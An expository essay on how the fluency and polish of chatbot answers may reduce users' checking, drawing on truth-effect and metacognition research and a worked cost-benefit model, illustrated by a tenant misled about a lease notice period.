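# How the polish of AI output affects whether people check it

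## What fluency is and why it might make checking seem unnecessary

Processing fluency is how easy it feels to perceive, read or understand something. Psychologists have studied it for several decades, partly because it affects people's judgments even where it may not be relevant. For example, people tend to rate a statement as truer when it is easy to understand. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write smooth, confident, well-formatted text whether or not the content is correct. Some researchers worry that people who find this text easy to read will feel they don't need to check it.

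Suppose a tenant in New South Wales has a six-month fixed-term lease, and her landlord, who wants to move back into the flat, has given her 65 days' notice. She asks a chatbot how much notice the landlord has to give. Within seconds it answers that the period is 90 days, in a short paragraph under a clear heading, with a sentence on what makes a notice valid, a link to the state government's renting pages and an offer to draft a letter to the landlord. She reads the reply in under a minute, finds nothing odd in it, accepts the offer and sends the letter. The reply is wrong, because the period for a fixed term of six months or less is 60 days. The landlord gave enough notice, and she has put off looking for another flat because of a rule that does not apply to her.

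*AI & tenancy advice* (Ross, 2026) describes how the Tenants' Union of New South Wales asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot about an invented tenant whose landlord wanted to move back in and had given 41 days' notice by text message. ChatGPT and Copilot both gave the impression that the notice period is always 90 days. Gemini got the period right but added a requirement for a statutory declaration from the owner, which its own sources did not mention. Ross judged all three answers broadly right, with some mistakes that could have had serious consequences for a renter. The errors were written as smoothly as the correct statements around them.

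Official chatbots can make such mistakes too. *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (The Markup, 2024) reports that New York City's chatbot answered no when asked whether landlords must accept tenants on rental assistance. City law bars landlords from rejecting tenants because of the source of their rent money, except in a few small buildings where the owner or the owner's relatives live. Renters still have sensible reasons to ask a chatbot. A lawyer writing for the University of Sussex cites Law Society data showing that 44% of the UK lacks access to a local housing advice provider, and notes that AI can tell a renter in seconds that the landlord must protect the deposit within thirty days.

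### Kinds of fluency

Reber and Greifeneder (2017), in *Processing Fluency in Education*, define fluency as a feeling. It is part of the reader's experience rather than a property of the text, so the same paragraph can be fluent for a housing lawyer and difficult for her client.

The feeling of ease has several sources. Perceptual fluency is ease of seeing or hearing, and clear black type on a white page is easier to read than pale grey type. Linguistic fluency comes from simple wording: "your landlord must give you 90 days" takes less work to read than "the requisite period of notification shall be not less than ninety days". Conceptual fluency comes from a fit with what a person already knows, so a tenant who had always assumed that landlords must give about three months' notice would find the 90-day rule easy to take in. Retrieval fluency is the ease with which something comes to mind,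 and *High fluency can improve recognition sensitivity based on learned metacognitive expectations* gives the lyrics of a favourite song as an example.

Researchers classify the sources of fluency differently. Schwarz et al. (2021), in a review of fluency in consumer judgment, count the complexity of a message among the sources of conceptual fluency. Wording deserves its own category when the text comes from a language model, because a model can make any claim simple to read, including one that fits badly with what the reader knows. Schwarz et al. also argue that the different sources produce much the same experience, so they use the term processing fluency without separating its perceptual and conceptual parts. If they are right, a reader cannot easily tell from the feeling alone whether a sentence was easy to read because she had met the idea before or because it was well presented. *Conceptual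 fluency in inductive reasoning* questions whether the effects of one kind of fluency carry over so freely to another.

### Ease as evidence

A metacognitive cue is a feeling about one's own thinking that one uses as evidence. For example, a student who recalls a date easily might conclude from that ease that she knows the period well, without checking what else she knows about it. Reber and Greifeneder think people rely on ease so readily because it is always available and takes no effort to consult, and because it can stand in for things a person can't inspect directly, such as how much she knows or how familiar a statement is.

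Schwarz et al. hold that people's beliefs about what makes thinking easy or hard are mostly correct, so the habit is reasonable. Familiar material, for example, really is easier to process than new material. But ease can come from the thing being judged or from something incidental, such as the print, and people are more sensitive to the feeling than to its source. They therefore attribute incidental ease to the thing itself, unless something draws their attention to the real source, which removes some or all of the feeling's influence. Much of the ease the tenant feels when reading about the notice period comes from the heading, the short sentences and the even tone, which the model could have used with any number of days.

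What a person concludes from how easily she processes something depends partly on the question she has in mind. Schwarz et al. describe how the same feeling of ease can support "I have seen this before" when the question is about memory and "this picture was clear" when it is about clarity. A person who wonders whether a claim is true may take ease as a sign that it is. Psychologists use the term "truth effect" for the tendency to rate statements as truer when they are repeated or easy to process.

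Ease may affect how hard a person thinks as well as what she believes. In the reasoning Reber and Greifeneder set out, information that is easy to process suggests that things are going well and she can carry on as before, while information that is hard to process suggests that something may be wrong and she should slow down. Disfluency, meaning felt difficulty in processing, whether accidental or added on purpose, would then prompt analytic thinking, which is slow, deliberate reasoning that can overrule a first impression.

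A related idea is the feeling of rightness, the sense, when a first answer comes to mind, that it is correct. *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning* describes an earlier proposal that this feeling arises from "answer fluency", the ease with which a person can generate an answer. That proposal is about answers people come up with themselves, whereas the tenant read a finished answer on her screen. Whether reading an answer affects people the same way as thinking of one is an open question, often overlooked in arguments about chatbots.

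### Polish, checking and reliance

Polish means the surface features that make a text look finished: correct grammar, smooth and confident wording, and tidy layout. A text can be polished without a well-designed interface. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) observes that paragraph structure, technical vocabulary and the tone of a conclusion can be enough to make readers treat a tentative interpretation as an established one. Polish is a property of the text, while fluency is the reader's feeling of ease, and a text can have one without the other. A law firm's memorandum is highly polished but may be exhausting to read, while a note on the back of an envelope that reads "60 days, ask the Tenants' Union" is fluent but unpolished.

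Checking here means any act that tests an answer, such as rereading it, working it out independently, questioning the model or opening a source. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) uses a narrower term, verification, and gives as examples consulting outside sources or experts and following up cited references. The broader definition suits this question better because an answer that is easy to read might discourage even pausing to reread it. It also includes checks of very different quality. If the tenant had typed "are you sure?" she would have checked, but calling a tenants' advice service would have been a far better test.

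Reliance is acting on AI output, and overreliance is acting on it when it is wrong. These definitions depend only on what the person did and whether the output was right, so the tenant overrelied when she sent the letter, however carefully she had thought beforehand. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, instead judges people by how they used the evidence they had. On his account, a reader who accepts a claim that her knowledge gives her no reason to doubt is well calibrated even if the claim is false, while accepting it because it sounded confident is bad calibration even if it is true. Both standards are useful. Outcomes are easier to count, but a count of wrong answers accepted includes some people who had no way of knowing better and leaves out everyone who trusted a correct answer for a bad reason.

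### The claim in five links

With these terms in hand, the worry about polished AI output comes to this:

1. Polished output is easier to process.
2. Ease of processing makes the output feel true.
3. Ease of processing lowers the urge to think further.
4. The reader therefore expects less from checking, because her estimated error rate (her own guess at how likely the answer is to be wrong) has gone down and the effort of checking has not.
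5. She makes fewer checks, and more errors pass into what she believes and does.

Ease of reading can make a claim feel true, and it can also weaken the reader's urge to think. Either effect might occur without the other, but both influence whether the reader thinks a check is worth making. Psychologists explain this kind of judgment with the expected value of control, which is the benefit a person expects from applying mental effort minus the burden of that effort. Kubsch describes something similar as a threshold. Because deep checking takes effort, readers begin it only when a claim seems to need enough scrutiny, and a confident presentation can keep a claim below that threshold even after its content has raised a doubt.

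Any of these links can fail while the others hold. Polished text may not feel especially easy to someone who reads chatbot prose all day. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* distinguishes absolute fluency, how easy something is to process, from relative fluency, how easy it is compared with other things. Schwarz et al. argue that people respond more to changes in ease than to a steady level of it. If every answer is equally smooth, readers may stop noticing the smoothness.

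A claim that is easy to read may still not feel true if it contradicts something the reader knows. Kubsch holds that readers automatically test claims against their existing beliefs. The tenant had no belief about short fixed terms for the answer to contradict. Her neighbour, who received a valid 60-day notice last year, would have sensed that something was wrong however good the prose was, although she might still have accepted the answer because of its confident tone.

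A person may also think hard about a claim that feels true. Schwarz et al. conclude that people attend more to content and less to ease when a topic matters to them personally, and few topics matter more than one's home. But people also rely on ease when they are distracted or short of mental capacity, and a renter facing a move is quite likely to be both. The theory therefore gives no firm prediction for her.

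A convincing answer does not necessarily make people think an error is unlikely. Someone might find a reply entirely convincing and still think chatbots get one legal question in ten wrong. If their home is at stake, that risk is worth a phone call. Even a person who has no doubts may check out of habit. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* allows that practice can make verification routine, so that it begins without much deliberation. For example, a paralegal who looks up the statute every time does not need to feel uneasy first. Conversely, a renter may want very much to check but have nobody to ask.

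Much writing on AI treats evidence that ease makes statements feel true as though it also showed that ease makes people check less. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, for example, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue, reasonably, that articulate prose was an imperfect sign of competence because it took education and editorial labour, and that generative AI can now produce it with little of that work. They then write that evidence on the truth effect suggests that ease of processing suppresses "epistemic vigilance", the evaluation people give to what others tell them. Of the four works they cite for this, three concern judgments of truth, and the fourth is the paper by Sperber and colleagues that developed the idea of epistemic vigilance. A higher truth rating is compatible with less scrutiny, but it is equally compatible with unchanged scrutiny, or with a reader who would have opened a source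 if one had been available.

Kubsch asserts nearly the whole sequence for AI but is more cautious about the evidence for it. He thinks evidence supports the link between evaluating a claim and processing it deeply, but says that vigilance as a measured disposition remains untested, especially when the AI is confidently wrong, as in the tenant's case. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which covers chatbots that institutions offer under their own names, distinguishes scepticism, verification and reliance, and notes that the literature less often establishes "the process between cue and reliance".

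People can also accept AI errors for reasons other than polish. The Landlord Law Blog, written for the British rental market, complains of tenants who look things up on ChatGPT and assume the answers must be right because a computer supplied them. Tenants like these would trust even a badly formatted reply with spelling mistakes. Their overreliance has nothing to do with fluency, so a high rate of accepted errors cannot by itself show that polish was the cause.

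If ease of reading discourages checking, an obvious remedy is to make text harder to read, for instance by using a less legible font or making AI output less smooth. Readers might then take the difficulty as a sign that something may be wrong and think again before they act.

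## Why statements that are easy to read feel true

Psychologists usually explain the effect of easy reading on belief as a misattribution. The tenant notices that the sentence about 90 days was easy to read but not why, so the claim seems a little truer to her than it would have in a clumsier sentence.

*Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (Schwarz, 2018) describes relying on ease of reading as one of the ordinary ways people judge a claim. People consider whether the claim fits with what they know, whether evidence supports it, whether others accept it and whether the source is credible. They can answer each question by examining the details, which takes effort, or by relying on how easily they processed the claim.

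### Repetition

The first evidence came from repeated statements, which are easier to read the second time. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino gave the same college students three lists of sixty plausible statements, two weeks apart. The lists mixed true and false statements about things the students were unlikely to know, such as whether basketball became an Olympic discipline in 1925. Twenty statements appeared on all three lists, and the other forty on each list were new. The students rated their confidence in each statement from one to seven. Their average rating for the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7, while their ratings for the others stayed level. On average, the students went from almost undecided about the repeated statements to only slightly inclined to believe them.

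Most later experiments use a shorter design, which Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) describe. People read a series of statements, then judge the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. Researchers can measure the truth effect by comparing a person's ratings of the same statement at the first and second encounter (the within-items measure), or by comparing ratings of repeated and new statements in the second phase (the between-items measure).

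A meta-analysis by Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), *The truth about the truth*, combined 51 studies and estimated the effect at d = 0.39 within items (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.49) and d = 0.50 between items (0.43 to 0.57). The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.5 medium-sized.

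The effect is robust, but the evidence for it is narrow. A later systematic search found 181 studies, all from Western universities, and most of them repeated trivia word for word within a single session. When researchers measured the effect twice in the same people, its size in a person on one occasion barely predicted its size on the other. The research therefore supports a claim about the average reader, but gives little reason to sort people into those who are swayed by easy statements and those who aren't.

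This work is hard to apply to chatbots for a more basic reason. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, but it also leaves a memory of the claim, and a person might reasonably think that something she has heard twice is more likely to be true. The tenant read the 90-day rule only once, so if repetition works mainly through memory, we can learn little from this work about how smooth prose affected her.

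### Ease without repetition

Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) credit Reber and Schwarz (1999) with the first test of whether repetition raises truth ratings by making statements easier to process. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, 229 undergraduates judged whether 32 statements about well-known and obscure cities, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. The statements appeared on a white screen, some in blue or red, which are easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. The students judged the harder statements true about as often as if they were guessing, and the easier ones true more often.

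Changing the colour of the type tests whether ease of reading makes a statement feel true more cleanly than repeating the statement does, because the colour gives no information about where a city such as Osorno is. But the effect of colour was small (d = 0.13), roughly a quarter the size of the repetition effect.

Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) tested repetition and visual clarity together in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*. Their 264 online participants read 28 trivia statements and rated how interesting each one was. They then saw 56 statements, half of them new and half paraphrases of those they had read. For example, "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag" became "Brobdingnag was the second place Gulliver went to in his journeys". The paraphrases shared little wording with the originals, so any gain in ease came mostly from the repeated meaning. Half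 of the 56 statements contrasted strongly with the background and half weakly. Some participants rated each statement on a six-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true", while the rest rated it from "ugly" to "pretty".

Repeated content raised the average truth rating from 4.09 to 4.52, whereas strong contrast raised it only from 4.26 to 4.36. The contrast was strong enough for participants to notice, since it raised beauty ratings from 3.44 to 4.44. In a second experiment, 102 people saw each statement for five seconds and learned only afterwards whether to judge its truth or its beauty. This time, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.82 points and contrast by 0.24.

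Vogel and colleagues conclude that people can tell different kinds of ease apart and rely most on the kind that seems relevant to the question. Schwarz et al. instead defend the view that the various sources of ease produce much the same experience. If Vogel and colleagues are right, the layout of a chatbot's reply should do more to make it look good than to make it seem true. But they also note that people may fall back on a less relevant cue when they have no better one, which may be why earlier studies that varied only visual clarity found an effect. Someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar rule often has no better cue.

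Other researchers doubt that ease explains the repetition effect at all. Unkelbach and Rom (2017) proposed that a statement seems true when it matches connected ideas already in memory. In one of their studies, people who had read "Othello was the last opera of Verdi" responded faster to "Falstaff was the last opera of Verdi" but rated it less true. If faster responses mean easier processing, the statement that was easier to process seemed less true. Vogel and colleagues reply that response times reflect both how easy a sentence is to see and how easy it is to understand, and that a good match with memory is a kind of conceptual fluency.

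If that reply is right, the two theories become hard to tell apart. Either way, the large and reliable effect depends on how a claim's content relates to what the reader has already taken in, which polish does not change. A chatbot's claim could still feel true because it repeats a common misconception in new words, as would have happened if the tenant had already seen the 90-day figure on a forum.

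### Wording

Experiments on wording are the closest match to the polish of AI output, because language models differ from other writers mostly in their wording. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh, in *Birds of a Feather Flock Conjointly(?)* (2000), compared rhyming sayings with non-rhyming versions that meant the same. One group might judge "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" while another judged "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". People rated the rhyming versions as more accurate. The usual explanation is that rhyme makes a sentence easier to process, but readers may instead take beauty as a sign of truth, or associate rhymes with old proverbs and the wisdom of earlier generations. Other researchers found no significant difference in credibility between rhyming and non-rhyming advertising slogans when they asked people about the slogans' content.

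Kara-Yakoubian and colleagues (2022) reported a similar gain in perceived truth for sentences with a mirrored structure, like "beauty is truth, truth beauty". Newman and colleagues (2014) found that people rated trivia claims as truer when the supposed source had a name that was easy to pronounce, even though the name didn't make the claim itself easier to read.

The evidence that concrete wording makes statements feel true is weaker. Earlier work suggested that people believe trivia more readily when it is written in concrete rather than abstract language. Henderson tested this with two experiments in a Registered Report, a format in which a journal reviews a study's plan before the researchers collect their data. The effects were d = 0.08 and d = 0.11, both smaller than in the original study, and both confidence intervals included zero.

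These experiments changed one feature of a single sentence. A chatbot's reply combines many such features over several paragraphs, and their combined effect may be larger than the effect of any one alone. Any estimate of how much larger would be a guess, and the small effects in these experiments give no reason to expect a large difference.

### When the reader knows better

The tenant did not know how long the notice period was, but knowing the answer does not always protect people. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2015) showed people false statements such as "A sari is the name of the short plaid skirt worn by Scots". Repetition made these statements seem truer, even to some people who could correctly answer "kilt" when asked what the skirt is called. The researchers proposed that people first judge a statement by how easy it is to process,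 and draw on what they know only when they are not relying on that ease.

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges this ordering, proposing that people consult their knowledge first and go by ease when they find nothing relevant. Both models fitted the existing data about equally well, so the researchers ran two new experiments designed to tell them apart, with 324 participants in total. The results strongly favoured the model in which knowledge comes first.

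The order matters for chatbots because people often ask them about things they don't know. If readers draw on their knowledge first, the tenant's neighbour, who remembers her own 60-day notice, should get some protection, but the tenant would still be exposed. If readers rely on ease first, both are at risk, and a lawyer skimming a smooth answer about her own field might be too. In either case, protection depends on the reader recalling the right fact while reading, and knowing a fact does not guarantee that.

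### Noticing the source of the ease

Psychologists call it discounting when a person realises that a feeling of ease came from something irrelevant and gives it less weight. There is good evidence that people do this when judging how much they like something. People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, but Vogel and colleagues note that those who become aware of the repetition correct for it. Similarly, the advantage of rhyming sayings shrank considerably when McGlone and Tofighbakhsh told participants to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its claim.

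Warnings do not always work, however. In a 1979 study, researchers told participants that repeated statements were no more likely to be true than new ones, and the participants still rated the repeated ones as truer. The rhyme instruction may have worked better because it directed people to the feature that made the sentence pleasant to read, whereas the 1979 warning gave them a fact about the odds, which they could accept without connecting it to how a particular sentence felt. If so, a notice that "this chatbot can make mistakes" would be less effective than a reminder that the chatbot writes just as smoothly when it is wrong. That is speculation, because neither study involved chatbots.

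People can also learn to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, argued that people treat ease as a sign of truth because the two tend to go together in their experience, so different experience should change how they interpret it. He first reproduced the usual effect by varying ease directly, then reversed it with a learning phase in which ease and truth were negatively correlated. In a third experiment, participants learned from coloured statements that easy-to-read ones tended to be false and hard-to-read ones true. They then applied this lesson to repetition, rating repeated statements as less true than new ones.

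This transfer has limits. In the experiments of Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), people found it harder to unlearn the link between ease and truth when the training used repetition than when it used colour. In another test, participants who had learned to distrust strong contrast judged statements that varied in both colour and repetition. They applied the new rule to contrast but still treated repeated statements as truer. So people may apply what they learned only to the cue they were trained on when the old cue is also present.

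An experienced chatbot user might similarly learn to ignore a confident tone and tidy headings, but she would need to find out often enough that smooth answers were wrong. The tenant may never find out whether hers was. Even a user who had learned to distrust style might still believe a false claim that felt familiar.

### Ease compared with what came before

The last limit comes from Wänke and Hansen (2015), who argue in *Relative Processing Fluency* that judgments depend more on relative fluency than on absolute fluency. Relative fluency includes how easy something is to process compared with what a person expected. In their example, a barbell that turns out to be made of light plastic feels strikingly light because the lifter had prepared for a heavy weight. A change is easier to notice than a steady state and is more likely to mean that something in the situation needs attention.

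Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2007), in *Discrepant fluency increases subjective truth*, used colours to make statements easy or hard to read. People read a series of statements that were all easy or all hard to read, followed by one that either matched the series or differed from it. They rated the last statement as truer when it was easy to read, but only if it differed from the ones before it.

Dechêne and three co-authors found the same pattern with repetition in 2009. Repeated statements gained credibility when they were mixed with new ones, but not when people saw only repeated statements. Wänke and Hansen also find support in the 2010 meta-analysis, where the between-items effect was larger than the within-items effect. They interpret this as new statements losing some credibility when they appear next to repeated ones. The meta-analysis is weaker evidence than the 2009 experiment because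 the confidence intervals of the two effects overlap.

Expectations can play the same role as a preceding series. In a 2008 study that Wänke and Hansen describe, participants first did four tasks that became steadily harder or steadily easier, which led them to expect a hard or easy fifth task. They then had to come up with either two arguments (easy) or eight (hard) for or against voting over the internet. How hard it was to find arguments affected their opinions only when it differed from what they had expected. Participants who found two arguments reported about the same ease whether or not they had expected it, so the surprise seems to have changed how much weight they gave the feeling without making it stronger.

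The colour evidence has since become doubtful. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies, one of them preregistered. They varied the length of the runs of easy-to-read and hard-to-read statements and, in one condition, had participants calibrate the colours first. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did make reading easier. But neither the contrast itself nor a sudden change in contrast affected truth ratings. After combining their results with the published studies, they concluded that colour contrast may affect judgments of truth less robustly than researchers had thought.

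This weakens the case that visual ease makes statements feel true, and one of the main tests of the comparison account. The 2009 finding on repeated statements and the study of arguments about voting are unaffected because neither relied on colour. The idea that ease counts most when it stands out is therefore still plausible, but it has less support than it did in 2015.

If this explanation is right, smoothness may affect belief less when everything a person reads is equally smooth. This is an inference, since none of these experiments used AI text or anything as long as a chatbot's reply. The closest parallel is the list that contained only repeated statements, where every item was easy to read and the truth effect disappeared. Someone who reads chatbot answers all day may likewise not become more confident in an answer because it is polished.

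How much the effect shrinks would depend on what the reader compares the answer with. The tenant may have come to the chatbot after struggling through a government page on notices to vacate and a forum thread full of conflicting advice, and the reply would be much easier to read than either. She may also expect anything about the law to be difficult, so a clear paragraph would pleasantly surprise her even if she had read nothing else that day. Neither reason would apply to a paralegal who uses the same chatbot every morning.

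Even a reader who has become used to polish can't find the mistake by noticing how easy each sentence feels, because the sentence about 90 days reads as easily as the rest. An awkward sentence in the same reply might stand out, and she could doubt it for its awkwardness even if it gave the right number of days.

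## How a reader decides whether checking is worth the effort

Checking the 90-day rule takes effort, so whether the tenant does it depends on more than whether she believes the rule. Researchers who study reasoning have tried to explain what prompts further thought by how people feel about an answer. Researchers who study mental effort describe people weighing the benefit of an action against the effort it takes. Polish could reduce checking under either explanation.

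### The feeling of rightness

People keep track of how well their own thinking is going. In *Meta-Reasoning*, Ackerman and Thompson (2017) compare this tracking to a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off. They think the tracking starts and stops mental effort in a similar way. It relies on cues, such as how quickly an answer came to mind or how familiar the subject is, and some of those cues have little to do with whether the answer is right.

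According to Thompson, fast, automatic thinking produces both a first answer and a feeling that it is right. The weaker that feeling, the more likely the person is to start thinking analytically instead of leaving the answer alone. To test this, Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook introduced the two-response method in 2011. People give the first answer that comes to mind, often under time pressure, and rate how right it feels. They then reconsider the problem without a time limit. The researchers record how long people spend rethinking and whether they change their answer.

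People who felt less sure of a first answer spent longer on it the second time and changed it more often. Ackerman and Thompson report that this pattern has since appeared in many reasoning tasks, from simple to complex.

The feeling can mislead. Suppose some of the artists are beekeepers, and all of the chemists are artists. It doesn't follow that some of the beekeepers are chemists, though it is tempting to think so, because the artists who keep bees might all be people who aren't chemists. Chater and Oaksford proposed in 1999 that people often answer such puzzles with a shortcut, copying the less informative of the two quantifiers (here "some") into the conclusion. In the 2011 work, people judged conclusions faster and felt more sure of their judgments when the conclusions fitted this shortcut than when they broke it. They also rethought those judgments less and changed fewer of them,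 whether or not the conclusion was logically valid.

So the feeling predicts effort much better than it predicts correctness. According to Ackerman and Thompson, the correlation between confidence and accuracy is modest on simple tasks and can be zero on difficult ones. This matters for chatbots because a cue unrelated to accuracy can still determine how much thought a reader gives an answer.

It is harder to establish whether the feeling causes the effort. Memory experiments support a causal link between how well people think they know something and how long they keep studying it. Ackerman and Thompson expect the same in reasoning "by extension". Most of the evidence on reasoning shows only that a weak feeling and long rethinking occur together, which could also happen if some other feature of the problem caused both.

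### Ease of answering and ease of reading

An answer can come to mind easily (answer fluency) even when the question is hard to read (low perceptual fluency). Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues (2013) measured both kinds of fluency in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues*. In the first two experiments, people drew conclusions from "if... then" statements, or weighed a description of a person against how common each type of person was in a group. The faster people produced a first answer, the more right it felt, and a stronger feeling of rightness predicted less rethinking and fewer changed answers.

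Across five experiments, making the problems harder to read did not change people's feeling of rightness or their later confidence. They spent longer thinking about the hard-to-read problems, but they didn't change their answers more often.

People seem to spend longer on hard-to-read problems because they think for longer, not just because they read more slowly. In *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency in the monitoring*, a reply to critics, Thompson, Ackerman and colleagues (2013) point out that people took no longer over these problems when they had to answer quickly. They took longer only when they were free to rethink, and in other experiments the difference remained after the researchers subtracted reading time. Thompson and colleagues suggest that difficult print creates a general unease that keeps people thinking, but that most people use the extra time to justify their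 first answer. The tenant might likewise read a badly printed reply twice and come away with better reasons for believing it.

The critics, Alter, Oppenheimer and Epley, had run earlier experiments suggesting that hard-to-read problems make people reason better, though later researchers have often failed to replicate that benefit. They argued that ease of reading helps make an answer come easily, so the two kinds of ease are not really separate. They also said they had already shown that people are less confident under difficult conditions. Thompson and colleagues replied that this evidence came from separate groups, who either did a task that involved no reasoning or predicted their confidence without solving the problems. When they asked people who were solving the problems, the print affected neither confidence nor the speed of first answers. If easy reading produced easy answering, first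 answers should have come faster when the print was easy to read.

If Thompson and colleagues are right, the research on the feeling of rightness gives polish a smaller role than it might seem to. The strong results concern answers that people produce themselves, whereas the tenant's answer came from a chatbot. A finished reply takes no work to obtain, so it might feel like an answer that came to mind instantly. That would explain why people accept chatbot answers in general, but not why they accept polished ones, since an unpolished reply is just as quick to obtain. Polish might instead work like clear print, which would shorten thinking a little without changing the feeling of rightness. Simple wording falls somewhere between answer speed and clear print, because it makes the claim itself easier to grasp, but these experiments did not vary wording.

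Difficulty can affect effort without changing how right an answer feels. When a task becomes difficult, a person might try harder or give up and do something else. In three experiments, Dreisbach and Fischer varied how easy items were to read (*If it's hard to read… try harder!*, 2011). The effect of an item's difficulty depended on whether the previous item had been easy or hard. Dreisbach and Fischer take this as a sign that people adjust their effort in response to difficulty, even when the task doesn't pull them towards two different answers at once.

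People made these adjustments from one item to the next in a task they had already agreed to do. A renter on her phone can stop reading whenever she likes, so she could more easily give up. If she turned to the chatbot after struggling with the government's page on notices, she responded to difficulty by switching to something easier.

### Weighing the check

A feeling that something may be wrong does not oblige anyone to act on it. Whether people do may depend on the expected value of control, for which Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen proposed a formula in 2013. Control here means directing one's thinking towards a goal instead of following habit or impulse. In simplified form:

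expected value of control = Σ (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome) − cost of control

The sign Σ means adding up the products for all the possible outcomes. The probabilities depend on how much effort a person applies, so the same reward can justify a lot of effort in one situation and none in another. A student may care a great deal about a grade and still not revise if she thinks the examiner marks at random. Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation* by varying both the size of the reward and how strongly effort affected the chance of getting it. Participants invested more effort when the reward was larger and when effort was more effective, and recordings of the brain's electrical activity showed separate traces of the two factors.

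The theory also allows for people who don't deliberate at all. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* describes control as something people apply when their default response would not get them what they want. Most chatbot users probably accept a reply that looks reasonable by default, while the paralegal who always looks up the statute checks by default.

The theory can be adapted to checking an AI answer. The adaptation is this text's own, and Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen did not propose it. Let *p* be the reader's estimated error rate, *d* the chance that a check would find the error if there is one, *L* the loss she would avoid by finding it, and *c* the cost of the check. (This *d* has nothing to do with the effect size d.) If she doesn't check, she expects to lose *p* × *L*. If she does, she still loses *L* whenever the answer is wrong and the check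 misses it, and she pays *c* in any case, so she expects to lose *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* + *c*. The difference between the two is what she expects to gain:

expected gain from checking = *p* × *d* × *L* − *c*

Suppose that sending the wrong letter would cost the tenant $400 because she would have to move in a hurry. A call to a tenants' advice service has an 80% chance of finding the mistake and costs her $10 worth of time and bother. These figures are invented. If she thinks the chatbot is wrong one time in ten, the expected gain from calling is 0.10 × 0.8 × 400 − 10, or $22, so she should call. If she thinks it is wrong one time in fifty, the expected gain is −$3.60, so she shouldn't. She breaks even when her estimated error rate is *p* = *c* / (*d* × *L*), which here is 10 / (0.8 × 400), or about 0.031.

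Because there is a threshold, a change in her confidence affects her decision only if it crosses that threshold. A reply that lowered her estimate from 10% to 4% would not stop her calling, but one that lowered it from 4% to 2% would. The threshold also falls as the stakes rise. If the wrong letter could cost her $4,000, calling would be worthwhile at any error rate above about 0.3%. If people do weigh checks like this, polish should matter least where the stakes are highest, provided that readers recognise the stakes.

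### Where polish could enter the calculation

People usually worry that polish lowers *p*, the reader's guess at how likely the output is to contain an error. She uses this guess to decide whether to check, but whether she is right to lower it depends on how often models actually err when they write well.

Polish could also lower *d*, at least for some checks. When every sentence in a reply fits with the others, rereading is unlikely to reveal a wrong number of days, because the number doesn't clash with anything around it. If the renter realises this, she may expect little from rereading and skip it. Polish doesn't affect a phone call in the same way, since the adviser hears her question and never sees the prose. Ackerman and Thompson note that people stop thinking about a problem either because they are satisfied with the answer or because they see no reasonable chance of finding the right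 one. A renter with nobody to ask is in the second position, so her *d* is low however doubtful she feels.

Polish may also encourage checking by lowering *c*, because clear text can be easier to check. When a reply gives one rule in one sentence and links to its source, the reader knows exactly what to look up, whereas with a rambling reply she first has to work out what it claims. If the clear version halves the cost of a check to $5, the expected gain is +$1.40 even at an estimated error rate of 2%, so the tenant should check. With *d* and *L* fixed, whether checking is worthwhile depends only on *p* divided by *c*, so polish discourages checking only if it reduces her estimate of the error rate by a larger proportion than it reduces the cost.

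Polish may also change which check a reader makes. Suppose that asking the chatbot "are you sure?" costs $1 and finds the error one time in ten. If she estimates a 10% chance of error, the phone call gains her $22 on average, after its cost, and the question gains her $3. At 3%, the call loses $0.40 on average, while the question still gains $0.20. So as she becomes less doubtful, she may give up the good check before the weak one, and a count of how many people "checked" would not show this change.

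By the same arithmetic, making text harder to read on purpose can fail to make people check it. The tenant doesn't call when she estimates a 2% error rate. A difficult font or a clumsier reply might make her uneasy enough to double that estimate to 4%. If nothing else changed, the expected gain from calling would rise to +$2.80 and she would call. But difficult text is also harder to check, because she has to work out what it claims and compare it with the source. If the cost of the check rises from $10 to $16, the expected gain is 0.04 × 0.8 × 400 − 16, or −$3.20, and she still doesn't call. To change her behaviour, a designer would have to raise her doubts without making them harder to resolve, for example by marking the doubtful claim and putting a link to the rule beside it.

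*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) defines a similar quantity, the verification surplus, in a mathematical model of employees who can hand tasks to an AI. It is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance that the employee detects the error, times the value to her of a correction, minus the burden of verifying. This version is more realistic in two ways. First, her chance of detecting an error rises with effort, with diminishing returns. In one form of the model, that chance is 1 − e^(−αs), where *s* is effort on a scale from 0 to 1 and α is her skill at spotting errors. With α = 1, she finds about 39% of errors at half effort and about 63% at full effort. Second, after finding an error she has to redo the task, which takes time and may not succeed.

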